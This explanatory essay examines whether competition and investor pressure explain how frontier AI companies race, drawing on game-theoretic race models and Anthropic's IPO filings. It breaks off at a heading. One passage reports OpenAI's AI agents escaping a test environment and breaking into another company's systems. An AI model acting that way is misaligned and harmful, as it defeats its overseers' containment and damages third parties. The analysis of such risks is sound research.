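# Do market incentives explain how frontier AI companies behave, and what would change it?

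## What conduct is in dispute, and what would it mean for incentives to explain it?

Frontier companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their models already write software and carry out research, and the people who run these companies expect later models to outdo humans at most intellectual work. Many of them also expect those models to be dangerous. They fear that criminals or states will use AI to design biological weapons or attack computer networks. They also fear losing control of the systems, because nobody has yet solved alignment, the problem of making sure that a very capable AI tries to do what people would want.

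The companies still continue to build quickly. One common explanation is that competition and pressure from investors make any firm that holds back fall behind, whoever runs it.

The warnings come from senior people. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) collects some of their estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and says that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) under control. Some readers took Hubinger's post for marketing because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, but the warnings predate the share sale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), a record of what company leaders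 have said about extreme risks, lists Amodei and three other Anthropic founders among the signatories of a well-known statement on extinction from AI.

Anthropic repeated the warning to investors in its October 2026 prospectus, which refers to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used the same document to put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. He also found that Anthropic told investors it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors.

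OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He also explained that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. He added that he was not calling a great acceleration the right collective choice.

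### What the companies do

The most visible conduct in dispute is how fast companies release models. Companies have at times completed safety tests only after release, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of frontier AI. Critics call this racing, which means developing capabilities as fast as possible because beating rivals is worth more than the safety lost. But a quick release doesn't prove racing, since the company may have judged the model safe.

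It is also hard to establish how much AI companies spend on safety. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year, but Epoch AI's breakdowns of company spending use categories such as research computing, other computing and staff, with none for safety. Such a category would be hard to define, because the same spending can serve both safety and products. Pachocki points out that training models on people's ratings of their answers was an advance in alignment and was also key to building the first AI assistants. Outsiders therefore tend to rely on cruder signs, such as OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems.

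Whether companies keep their safety promises is also in dispute. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These frameworks set out the risks a company will test for and the safeguards it will apply, and most such commitments remain voluntary. Companies have acted on some promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and two months later he reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the work had begun. The record on other promises looks worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 2024 newspaper report in which OpenAI employees said the company had failed the first test of its promise to make its AI safe.

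The evidence from lobbying is mixed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers more open about safety, and he asks for binding tests as well. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complains about technology companies that say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. But Pachocki's essay favors mandatory safety standards and names outside auditors as one way to enforce them.

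Finally, companies sometimes hold back at the expense of their business, so an explanation in which they always choose revenue will not fit the record. Anthropic refused terms that would have let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The two sides were still in court in the autumn, and Nolan notes that Anthropic warns investors of lost or delayed sales however the case ends. OpenAI paused some of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped a test environment that summer and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

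### Four terms

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's action that falls on others and does not appear in the firm's accounts. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, someone uses an AI model to make sexual images of a real person. The victim bears the harm, and the developer's costs stay the same. A catastrophe would harm AI executives too, but each would bear a tiny share of the loss, while their firm collects much of the gain from developing the technology early. Even if a court finds a company liable, other people bear any losses that exceed its insurance and assets. Anthropic tells investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

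Discounting means counting a future cost or benefit for less than the same amount today. A company discounts when it takes this quarter's revenue from an early release and puts off safety research that its models will need years from now. At a rate of 20% a year, a harm of $100 billion ten years away counts for about $16 billion today (100 divided by 1.2 to the tenth power), while the same harm one year away counts for about $83 billion. Discounting can therefore explain less of a company's conduct when its leaders expect trouble soon, as frontier leaders tend to. Amodei, for example, worries about what a swarm of misaligned AI agents could do to the internet within 6 to 12 months.

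In a competition for first place, the winner gains far more than those close behind. For instance, the first company whose models do AI research well could use them to build the next generation and extend its lead. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models AI development as this type of race, like the races for patents and new drugs, and points out that if developers believe they are in a race, some will feel obliged to cut corners even if the race isn't real.

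In a structural explanation, a firm's market position and funding explain its conduct, so other leaders in its place would act much the same. Applied to OpenAI, this implies that the company would be pursuing self-improving AI under almost any chief executive. If the explanation is right, the conduct should stay roughly the same when only the leaders change, but it should change when the market or the funding does, even under the same leaders. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argued early on that competition was likely to push even companies that wanted to take more care into acting like the rest.

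Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the same thing from inside. In a thread summarized in *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026), he wrote that staff understand the risks but feel trapped, because they believe less careful developers will take their place if they slow down. Coxon did not think this excused anyone, and a structural explanation is not a defense. Such an explanation can also be partial. Market pressure might set the general pace of the field and still leave a chief executive free to turn down a military contract.

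### Profit, competition and capitalism

"It's the incentives" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The mildest claim is that AI companies want to make money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues something like this about Amodei. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". That may well be right, but the wish for profit predicts less than it seems to, because care can also be profitable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists commercial reasons for care, including products that customers value more, a reputation to protect, and lawsuits and fines to avoid. A profit-seeking firm with no rivals and a patient owner might go quite slowly. The law also doesn't require every frontier company to put profit first.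 Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". How much protection this legal form gives in practice is a separate question.

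A stronger claim is that competition leaves firms little choice. Bengio and colleagues say that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Investors add to the pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years, and notes that frontier companies have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that spending. The pressure doesn't depend on greed, since a charity with the same computing bills and rivals would feel much of it.

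Amodei accepts part of this. He writes of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", but he also thinks competition can improve safety, because rivals copy the safety practices that attract recruits to Anthropic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a civilizational catastrophe, similarly argues that what is rational for each competitor may not be safest for all of them together. It adds that liability, coordination or the value of a reliable product can change the result. Researchers use formal models of races to try to identify when this happens.

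If competition is the problem, the natural remedy is a common rule that binds every competing firm at once. Staff at several rival companies signed a statement along these lines in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. People who feel trapped in a race would make this request, but so would people who want credit for caution without making sacrifices, so we can't infer the signers' motives from the request alone.

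The broadest claim is that capitalism as a system is to blame. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders made a version of it in August 2026 in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published on Schneier on Security. They start from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's remark that most fears about AI are really fears about capitalism, and they try to separate the two. They count it as a technological problem when a model mixes up facts or falls for a stupid trick. They treat who pays for the electricity, who shares in the gains and whether publishers lose their income as questions about incentives. For example, the same AI assistant could give each doctor in a practice more time with patients, or the managers could use it to give one doctor five times the patients and fire the other four.

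They apply this to speed as well, arguing that companies choose to keep retraining models at the largest possible scale because of market incentives, and that nothing in the technology requires it. They contrast this with Chinese developers, who give away smaller and cheaper models, and with Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built with licensed data, existing public computers and hydropower.

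The contrasts show that different funding can produce different AI, but they are weaker evidence about racing. Apertus is not a frontier model, so it is not evidence of how a public laboratory would behave if it had a chance to lead. Chinese developers still compete with each other and with American firms. The essay is also mostly about who benefits from AI and who is harmed, and it says little about catastrophe. Under its own classification, an AI that escapes human control would seem to be a technological problem, though market incentives may bring it on sooner. Schneier and Sanders want to steer AI rather than slow it down, using taxes, environmental charges, wider duties for company directors and strong antitrust enforcement.

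That last item, breaking up large technology companies, shows why the claims should be kept separate. A breakup might spread power and wealth more widely, as a critic of the system wants. But it might also put more firms in the race, which would add to the pressure to rush if competition is what makes them rush.

### Other explanations

Incentives are one of several possible explanations, and some of the others overlap with them. For example, a leader's belief that "someone worse will take our place" is also a description of a market.

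One rival explanation is that the companies' leaders act on their beliefs. Amodei holds that declining to build AI would deprive people of cures and prosperity, or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Someone who believes this would build AI even without pressure from investors.

Another explanation is rivalry between states. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause, saying that China would not pause either, Axios reported. On this view, governments want speed for strategic reasons, and the companies act within the limits governments set.

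A third possible explanation is company culture, meaning the habits and convictions that founders bring and hiring reinforces. People who come to think the work is too dangerous tend to leave, as Coxon did, and those who remain shape the culture.

The last explanation is scientific uncertainty about the risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in useless measures and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Even the alarming percentages are imprecise. Axios notes that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Companies may press on because the people in them do not know how much they should slow down given the danger.

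## Why would competition push careful firms to hurry, and when would it not?

A catastrophe would ruin the company that caused it along with everyone else, so even a selfish firm has a reason to slow down. Anyone who blames competition for the hurry has to explain why that reason isn't enough. Economists and game theorists have tried to explain this with models of races, several of which appeared in 2026. They disagree about how hard it is to escape the pressure to hurry. Most of the disagreement is about how much second place is worth and whether firms can see and respond to what their rivals do.

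### Two firms and a table

Suppose two firms, A and B, share a market worth 100 (the numbers here are invented), and each must choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, nothing goes wrong and each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both race, neither gets ahead, so each again gets 50. But if one or both race, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, which reduces their expected payoffs by a fifth. Each cell gives A's expected payoff and then B's.

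| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| **A races** | 72, 8 | 40, 40 |

Firm A does better by racing whatever firm B does. If B slows down, A can expect 72 from racing and 50 from slowing down. If B races, A can expect 40 from racing and 8 from slowing down. B reasons the same way, so both race and expect 40 each, although they could have had 50 each by slowing down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In this structural explanation, neither firm has misjudged the danger, and a new chief executive facing the same payoffs would make the same choice.

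Suppose a firm that races alone can expect only 45 instead of 72, and the other payoffs stay the same. A now prefers to slow if B slows, because 50 beats 45, but still prefers to race if B races. Slowing together and racing together are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

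Greater danger can turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. This happens when the chance of catastrophe reaches about 44%, where the expected payoff from racing alone (90 times the chance of survival) falls to the 50 each firm gets if both slow down. At a 50% chance of catastrophe, a firm that races alone expects 45, two racing firms expect 25 each, and a firm left behind expects 5. A firm still does better by slowing down only if it is more than 80% sure its rival will slow too. At a 70% chance of catastrophe, it needs to be only about 34% sure.

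Much of the dispute over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is about that one payoff. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the dilemma as central to the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It argues that supporters of racing overrate the prize, underrate the danger and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, racing isn't in a player's own interest.

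*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, such as the United States and China. The countries tend to speed up when the advantage of developing AGI first exceeds the perceived risk of rushing. When the risk is greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that greater danger does not ease the pressure to hurry once a race has begun. In the right-hand column of the table, B is already racing, so the catastrophe may happen whatever A does. A gets half of the market by racing and a tenth by waiting. The same chance of survival multiplies both payoffs, so racing is worth five times as much as waiting whether the danger is 20% or 90%. Tan calls this a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational players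 deploy a technology that they expect to leave them worse off. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller disasters won't work as warnings, because they don't reduce the value of finishing first.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because Abraham and colleagues describe players deciding whether to start a race, while Tan describes players whose rivals have already started. Tan's result also requires that A's own racing add nothing to the danger. If each racing firm instead brought its own separate chance of catastrophe, then with the market shares above, A would stay out of B's race only if that chance exceeded 80%, so Tan's conclusion would mostly hold. But if the slower firm kept 40 of the market instead of 10, and the faster one took 60, A would stay out at anything above 20%. Tan's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption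 that second place is worth almost nothing. Today's market doesn't look like that, since several frontier companies sell competing models, though Tan has in mind a technology more decisive than today's models.

### Skimping on safety in a crowded field

The formal study of AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In their model, several teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. A team that lowers its safety is therefore more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

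When no team knows how skilled anyone is, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en. Here n is the number of teams, and μ is the highest skill a team can have, so a larger μ means that skill matters more and corner-cutting matters less. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing to another team that succeeds, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving e lowers the chance to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

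Companies can race out of sincere conviction as well as for profit. A company that thinks its rivals would misuse AI feels more enmity toward them than one that only wants their customers, so it will cut more corners to beat them.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that giving teams more information makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% once everyone's skill is public, because closely matched teams cut corners to stay in front. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) finds that letting teams see each other's skill is more dangerous than each team knowing just its own, but only when a small lead practically settles the race. When luck plays a larger part, publicizing skill levels often makes the race safer, because teams that discover a wide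 gap between them compete less.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each split a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. Dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The older model suggests this happens because a firm's own safety work matters only if that firm wins, which happens half the time with two equal firms and a tenth of the time with ten. The benefit of a little extra speed doesn't shrink in the same way.

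Above a certain number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms themselves, but they race anyway. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and otherwise pays the winner 100. Even a firm certain to win would expect −20 (40 minus 60), so two firms in this position would both prefer that nobody build it. But if one drops out and the other continues, the one that dropped out expects −60, assuming its exit doesn't make the race any safer. If it stays in and has an even chance of winning, it expects −40. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that firms continue because "other firms are racing" and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. This could explain why a leader would build AGI while wishing that nobody were building it.

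In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. The extra resources can also lower the risk when there are few firms, because firms put some of the money into safety, but they raise it in a crowded market. The paper therefore suggests that mergers or a cautious public project could help in some circumstances. It also suggests that one firm can slow the others by committing convincingly to more safety and less speed.

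### What the prize adds to the pace

These models show whether competition pushes firms to speed up or slow down, but not by how much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the size of the effect. It models three frontier labs during a takeoff, defined as the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, and keeps that share throughout. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

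More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe strikes given that it hasn't struck already. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Each month of delay lowers the total hazard over the takeoff, and a lab accepts the delay if the reduction is large enough. The model's conclusions depend on how large it has to be.

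If a common rule slows all three labs equally, the only drawback of delay for them is impatience, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. They therefore accept another month of delay whenever it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

When each lab decides for itself, a lab that waits a month while the others carry on produces only a third of the safety gain that the industry would get if all three waited, but it still bears the full loss from its own delay. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by everyone would save at least 0.75 points. Gan calls this the hazard externality, which includes only the losses that labs impose on one another. Even the common rule leaves out harm to the public, so it gives the pace that is best for the labs, which may differ from the pace that is best for society.

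The last factor is a contest for commercial leadership. In Gan's baseline, this prize makes up half of the industry's value at the end of the takeoff, and labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win it. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. A lab that waits alone lowers its own odds, which raises the saving it demands by another 7.5 points, to about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much as under the common rule. The common rule removes this loss because all three labs wait together and nobody's odds change.

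| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only (no hazard externality) | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only (no contest) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months is a calculation from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

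How much the contest contributes to the risk depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the racing labs' chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If the hazard externality is removed first, the chance drops to 33%, and then removing the contest lowers it to 6%, which is only 39% of the improvement. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders.

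The answers differ so much because the causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times the reduction in hazard to justify giving up any private gain, including its odds of winning the prize. The balance also depends on the chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25% instead, the contest's share is 69% when removed first and 20% when removed second, an average of 44%, so the hazard externality explains more than the contest does.

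None of this measures how strongly the real market rewards speed. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and chose a contest strong enough to make them do so. Impatience and the hazard externality account for 0.75 of the 8.3 points at that speed, and Gan set the contest to supply the rest. If the contest were half as strong, labs would spend 8% of their computing power on capability research and take 29 months, while a contest twice as strong would lead them to spend 95% and take less than 15 months.

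In Gan's model, if the danger at full speed is below about 12%, no level of competition fits the assumed pace, apparently because impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to push labs at least that fast. A danger that low is plausible, since Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, although a full-speed takeoff should be riskier than the futures those researchers had in mind. The case for slowing down also depends on labs using the extra time well. If safety research taught them nothing, a longer takeoff would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems, and in the model even a common rule would not slow anyone.

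In the model, one careful lab acting alone reduces the risk far less than all three acting together. If a single lab cuts its research to the common-rule level, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three made the cut. Rivals therefore respond to restraint, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect, but not by much. When the prize is small compared with the rest of what labs stand to lose, rivals may even respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

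Gan also finds that the danger grows with the number of racing labs, calculating a 53% chance of catastrophe with two labs and 81% with four. The two papers reach this result under different assumptions, since Gan's new labs bring their own computing power instead of dividing up a fixed pool. If each new lab also brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

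### When firms hold each other back

Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release a new AI now or test it privately and release it later. The first to release gains market share. But the firms' systems are similar, so an early release also lets the rival learn whether its own system is likely to be safe. If private testing is unreliable, that information is valuable, and each firm would like the other to go first.

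As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the market passes through three stages. Firms release too early at first, then too hesitantly compared with what would maximize their joint profits, and in the end neither would release early even if they coordinated. Some of the early releases come from "fear of missing out". As in the stag hunt, waiting together would be stable, but each firm rushes because it expects the other to.

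The firms in this model can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives harmful advice better than it fits an AI that escapes human control, because nobody can learn from a rival's mistake if it destroys everyone. Tan makes this point about learning from mistakes to criticize older economic work on investment, in which waiting protects a firm from the first mover's errors.

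*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) more directly challenges the idea that profit makes racing inevitable. Amodei had called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. The paper examines when firms that care only about profit would do this without government involvement.

In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a constant speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more advanced firm passes the level that safety has reached. Beyond that level, both firms face a hazard that would end their profits for good. Pacing means both firms advance at exactly g.

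A firm's profits rise at a rate α as its own capability grows and fall at a rate β as its rival's does, so when both race, profits grow at α − β. The firms discount future profits at a rate r. If they start level with safety and pace forever, each dollar of current annual profit is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

If they race forever, and the hazard is constant at λ, it is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

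Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard reduces the value of every future year, because the firms may not survive to see it.

If r = 0.10, α − β = 0.04 and g = 0.5, with time in years, pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.02), or 12.5. Racing is worth 1/(0.06 + λ), which is about 14.3 at a hazard of 1% a year and about 9.1 at 5%. The two are equal when λ = 0.02, roughly a 2% chance of disaster each year, and joint pacing is better for both firms at any higher hazard.

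A 1% annual chance of catastrophe would alarm most people, but these firms would still race, and an agreement between them wouldn't help because neither would want to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and they note that firms that cared about wider losses would slow down more readily.

Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because firms give up less growth by pacing. If g rises to 0.8 in the example, firms do better by pacing at any hazard above 0.8% a year. The discount rate r doesn't affect this cutoff when the hazard is constant, but it does when the hazard grows as firms get further ahead of safety, because patient firms give more weight to the worse dangers that come later.

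Even if both firms would gain by pacing together, each might be tempted to break away and build a lead. In the basic model, neither can build one, because each firm sees its rival's progress immediately and races if the other does. A firm that breaks away therefore gets only the payoff from joint racing. In the table at the start, this rules out the 72 and leaves a choice between 50 for pacing together and 40 for racing together. Above the 2% cutoff, the threat of a permanent race can keep both firms pacing. Below it, either firm would gain by breaking away.

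Racing can also last when the hazard is above 2%, because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses ground. It will accept that loss only if the hazard exceeds a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 4% when α is 0.08 and β is 0.04. The firms therefore race below 2%, and a policy of always racing stops being stable above 4%. Between 2% and 4%, they may pace or race depending on what they expect of each other.

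Companies build and use models internally before releasing them, so rivals don't see their progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay before a firm can observe its rival's progress. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival can never undo. With the numbers above, pacing can survive a delay of up to about eight years when the hazard is 3% a year, but only up to about eight months when it is 2.1%. If every rate in the example were ten times higher, these limits would be about ten months and three weeks. Above the 4% cutoff, pacing can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track companies' internal models could shorten the delay.

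Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes restraint possible. The results differ because teams in the older model choose their level of safety once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only cut more corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other as they go, so each can punish the other for racing.

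The same difference explains much of the conflict with Gan's model, in which a voluntary promise to slow down would collapse. Labs in that model fix their research shares for the entire takeoff, so they cannot punish a lab that breaks its promise. Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the results. Actual companies can adjust their plans from month to month, which favors Fudenberg and Koh's approach, but they would need to see a rival's acceleration in time for their response to matter.

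Fudenberg and Koh also make other assumptions that are generous to the firms: that a safe path exists, that everyone knows where it is, and that safety advances at a steady speed at no cost to them. Pacing also works only if capabilities don't start too far ahead of safety. If they do, the leading firm loses too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it races on. Pachocki's warning about unsolved alignment suggests that real companies may be approaching the point where profit alone would no longer give them a reason to pace.

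### From models to companies

Models like these can show that an explanation is coherent. In them, a leader who fears a catastrophe and responds sensibly to a rival's speed may still choose to race. Company leaders who hurry toward a technology they call catastrophic could therefore be both sincere and rational.

Companies that race while warning of danger could be in a prisoner's dilemma, but they could also be in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, or they could privately think the hazard is too low to justify slowing down. The remedy depends on the explanation. Inspections that let each company see its rivals slow down might be enough in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties. If the companies think the hazard is low, they don't want an agreement at all.

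Gan's calculation can't separate these possibilities, because it takes the speed of the race as given and attributes whatever impatience and shared hazard don't explain to competition for a commercial prize. If labs spent half their computing power on capability research because their founders believed in a mission, or because the government wanted to stay ahead of China, the same method would still attribute the extra speed to the prize. Showing that the prize is responsible would require a separate estimate of what a month's lead earns a company, and evidence that companies slow down when a lead is worth less.

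## Can a company's legal form protect its mission from its investors?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected commercial pressure and set up unusual legal structures to resist it. OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to a trust with no financial stake in the company. If such structures work, two companies with the same rivals and costs could behave differently because different people make the final decisions.

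### The selection argument

One version of the structural explanation predicts that legal protections will fail however well lawyers draft them. Training a frontier model takes more money and computing power than a young company can earn, so it depends on investors and suppliers, who prefer companies that promise high returns. A company that gives up too much profit for its mission raises less money, trains weaker models and falls behind the frontier. The companies that remain at the frontier are the ones that promised high returns, whatever their founders wanted.

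Less principled companies could take over the frontier even if nobody is greedy and every company stays as principled as it was at the start. A trust could stop a company from releasing a model, but it couldn't make anyone fund the company's next model.

The strength of this effect depends on how much investors expect the mission to cost them. Suppose (with invented numbers) that two companies each need to raise 100. Investors value one at 1,000, so it sells 10% of its shares. They expect the other to sacrifice 40% of its profits for its mission, so they value it at 600, and it has to sell about 17%. After five such rounds, the original owners of the profit-seeking company still hold 59% of it, while those of the mission-driven company hold 40%. The mission has made raising money more expensive, but both companies can still do it. The mission-driven company loses access to funding only if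 investors expect so large a sacrifice that they won't invest on any terms its owners can accept. Its owners might also lose voting control as their stake shrinks.

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) brings together several related pressures that legal scholars have described. It cites a 2025 Harvard Law Review note, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which calls employees with shares "superstakeholders" because they will care more about profit than about the social mission. The note concludes that drift toward profit may be "inevitable". Fried and Reiter also cite Gad Weiss, who observes that venture capitalists who invest in stages can press a company to give safety a lower priority. Someone who looked only at today's frontier companies would have trouble telling whether drift had changed them from within or selection had put them in the place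 of other companies.

### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish its finances and many of its contracts, which allows a partial test of the question. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.2 billion and its operating loss at $1.26 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic also recorded a loss of about $80 billion that had little to do with its operations. Mowshowitz explains that this loss came from revaluing notes that would turn into shares. As the share price rose, the company's debt to the noteholders grew on paper. He puts the company's cash flow for the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

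Anthropic depends on investors to pay for the computing power it has ordered for later, not to keep today's business running. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts those commitments at roughly $900 billion as of the final prospectus, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If sales stopped growing, the commitments due in those twelve months would exceed the company's entire revenue.

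Anthropic could still pay that bill. It had about $131 billion on hand before the listing and expects to keep another $117 billion from selling shares, which together would cover the year's commitments about three times over. But the full $900 billion is more than thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could therefore afford a slow year, but it would have to grow much larger to honor all the contracts it has signed.

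Some of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it, on terms that reward growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts let Google make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash as rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and used AMD's chips.

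A company that slowed down to let safety work catch up would probably sell less and install fewer chips. It could then lose some of this funding without a shareholder vote, which supports the selection argument better than anything else in the prospectus. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The listing also weakened these rights a little, because Google and AMD bought $12.5 billion of shares in it, replacing the same amount of funding that had depended on Anthropic meeting conditions.

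Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that holders of Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The public offering still raised about $81 billion before the underwriters exercised their option to buy more shares.

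That sale shows that investors will pay for a company they cannot control, which refutes the crude form of the selection argument. It doesn't refute a subtler form, because the buyers may not have expected the mission to cost them much. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too. An investor who believed that gave up a veto over a slowdown that was unlikely to happen.

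### The founders' votes

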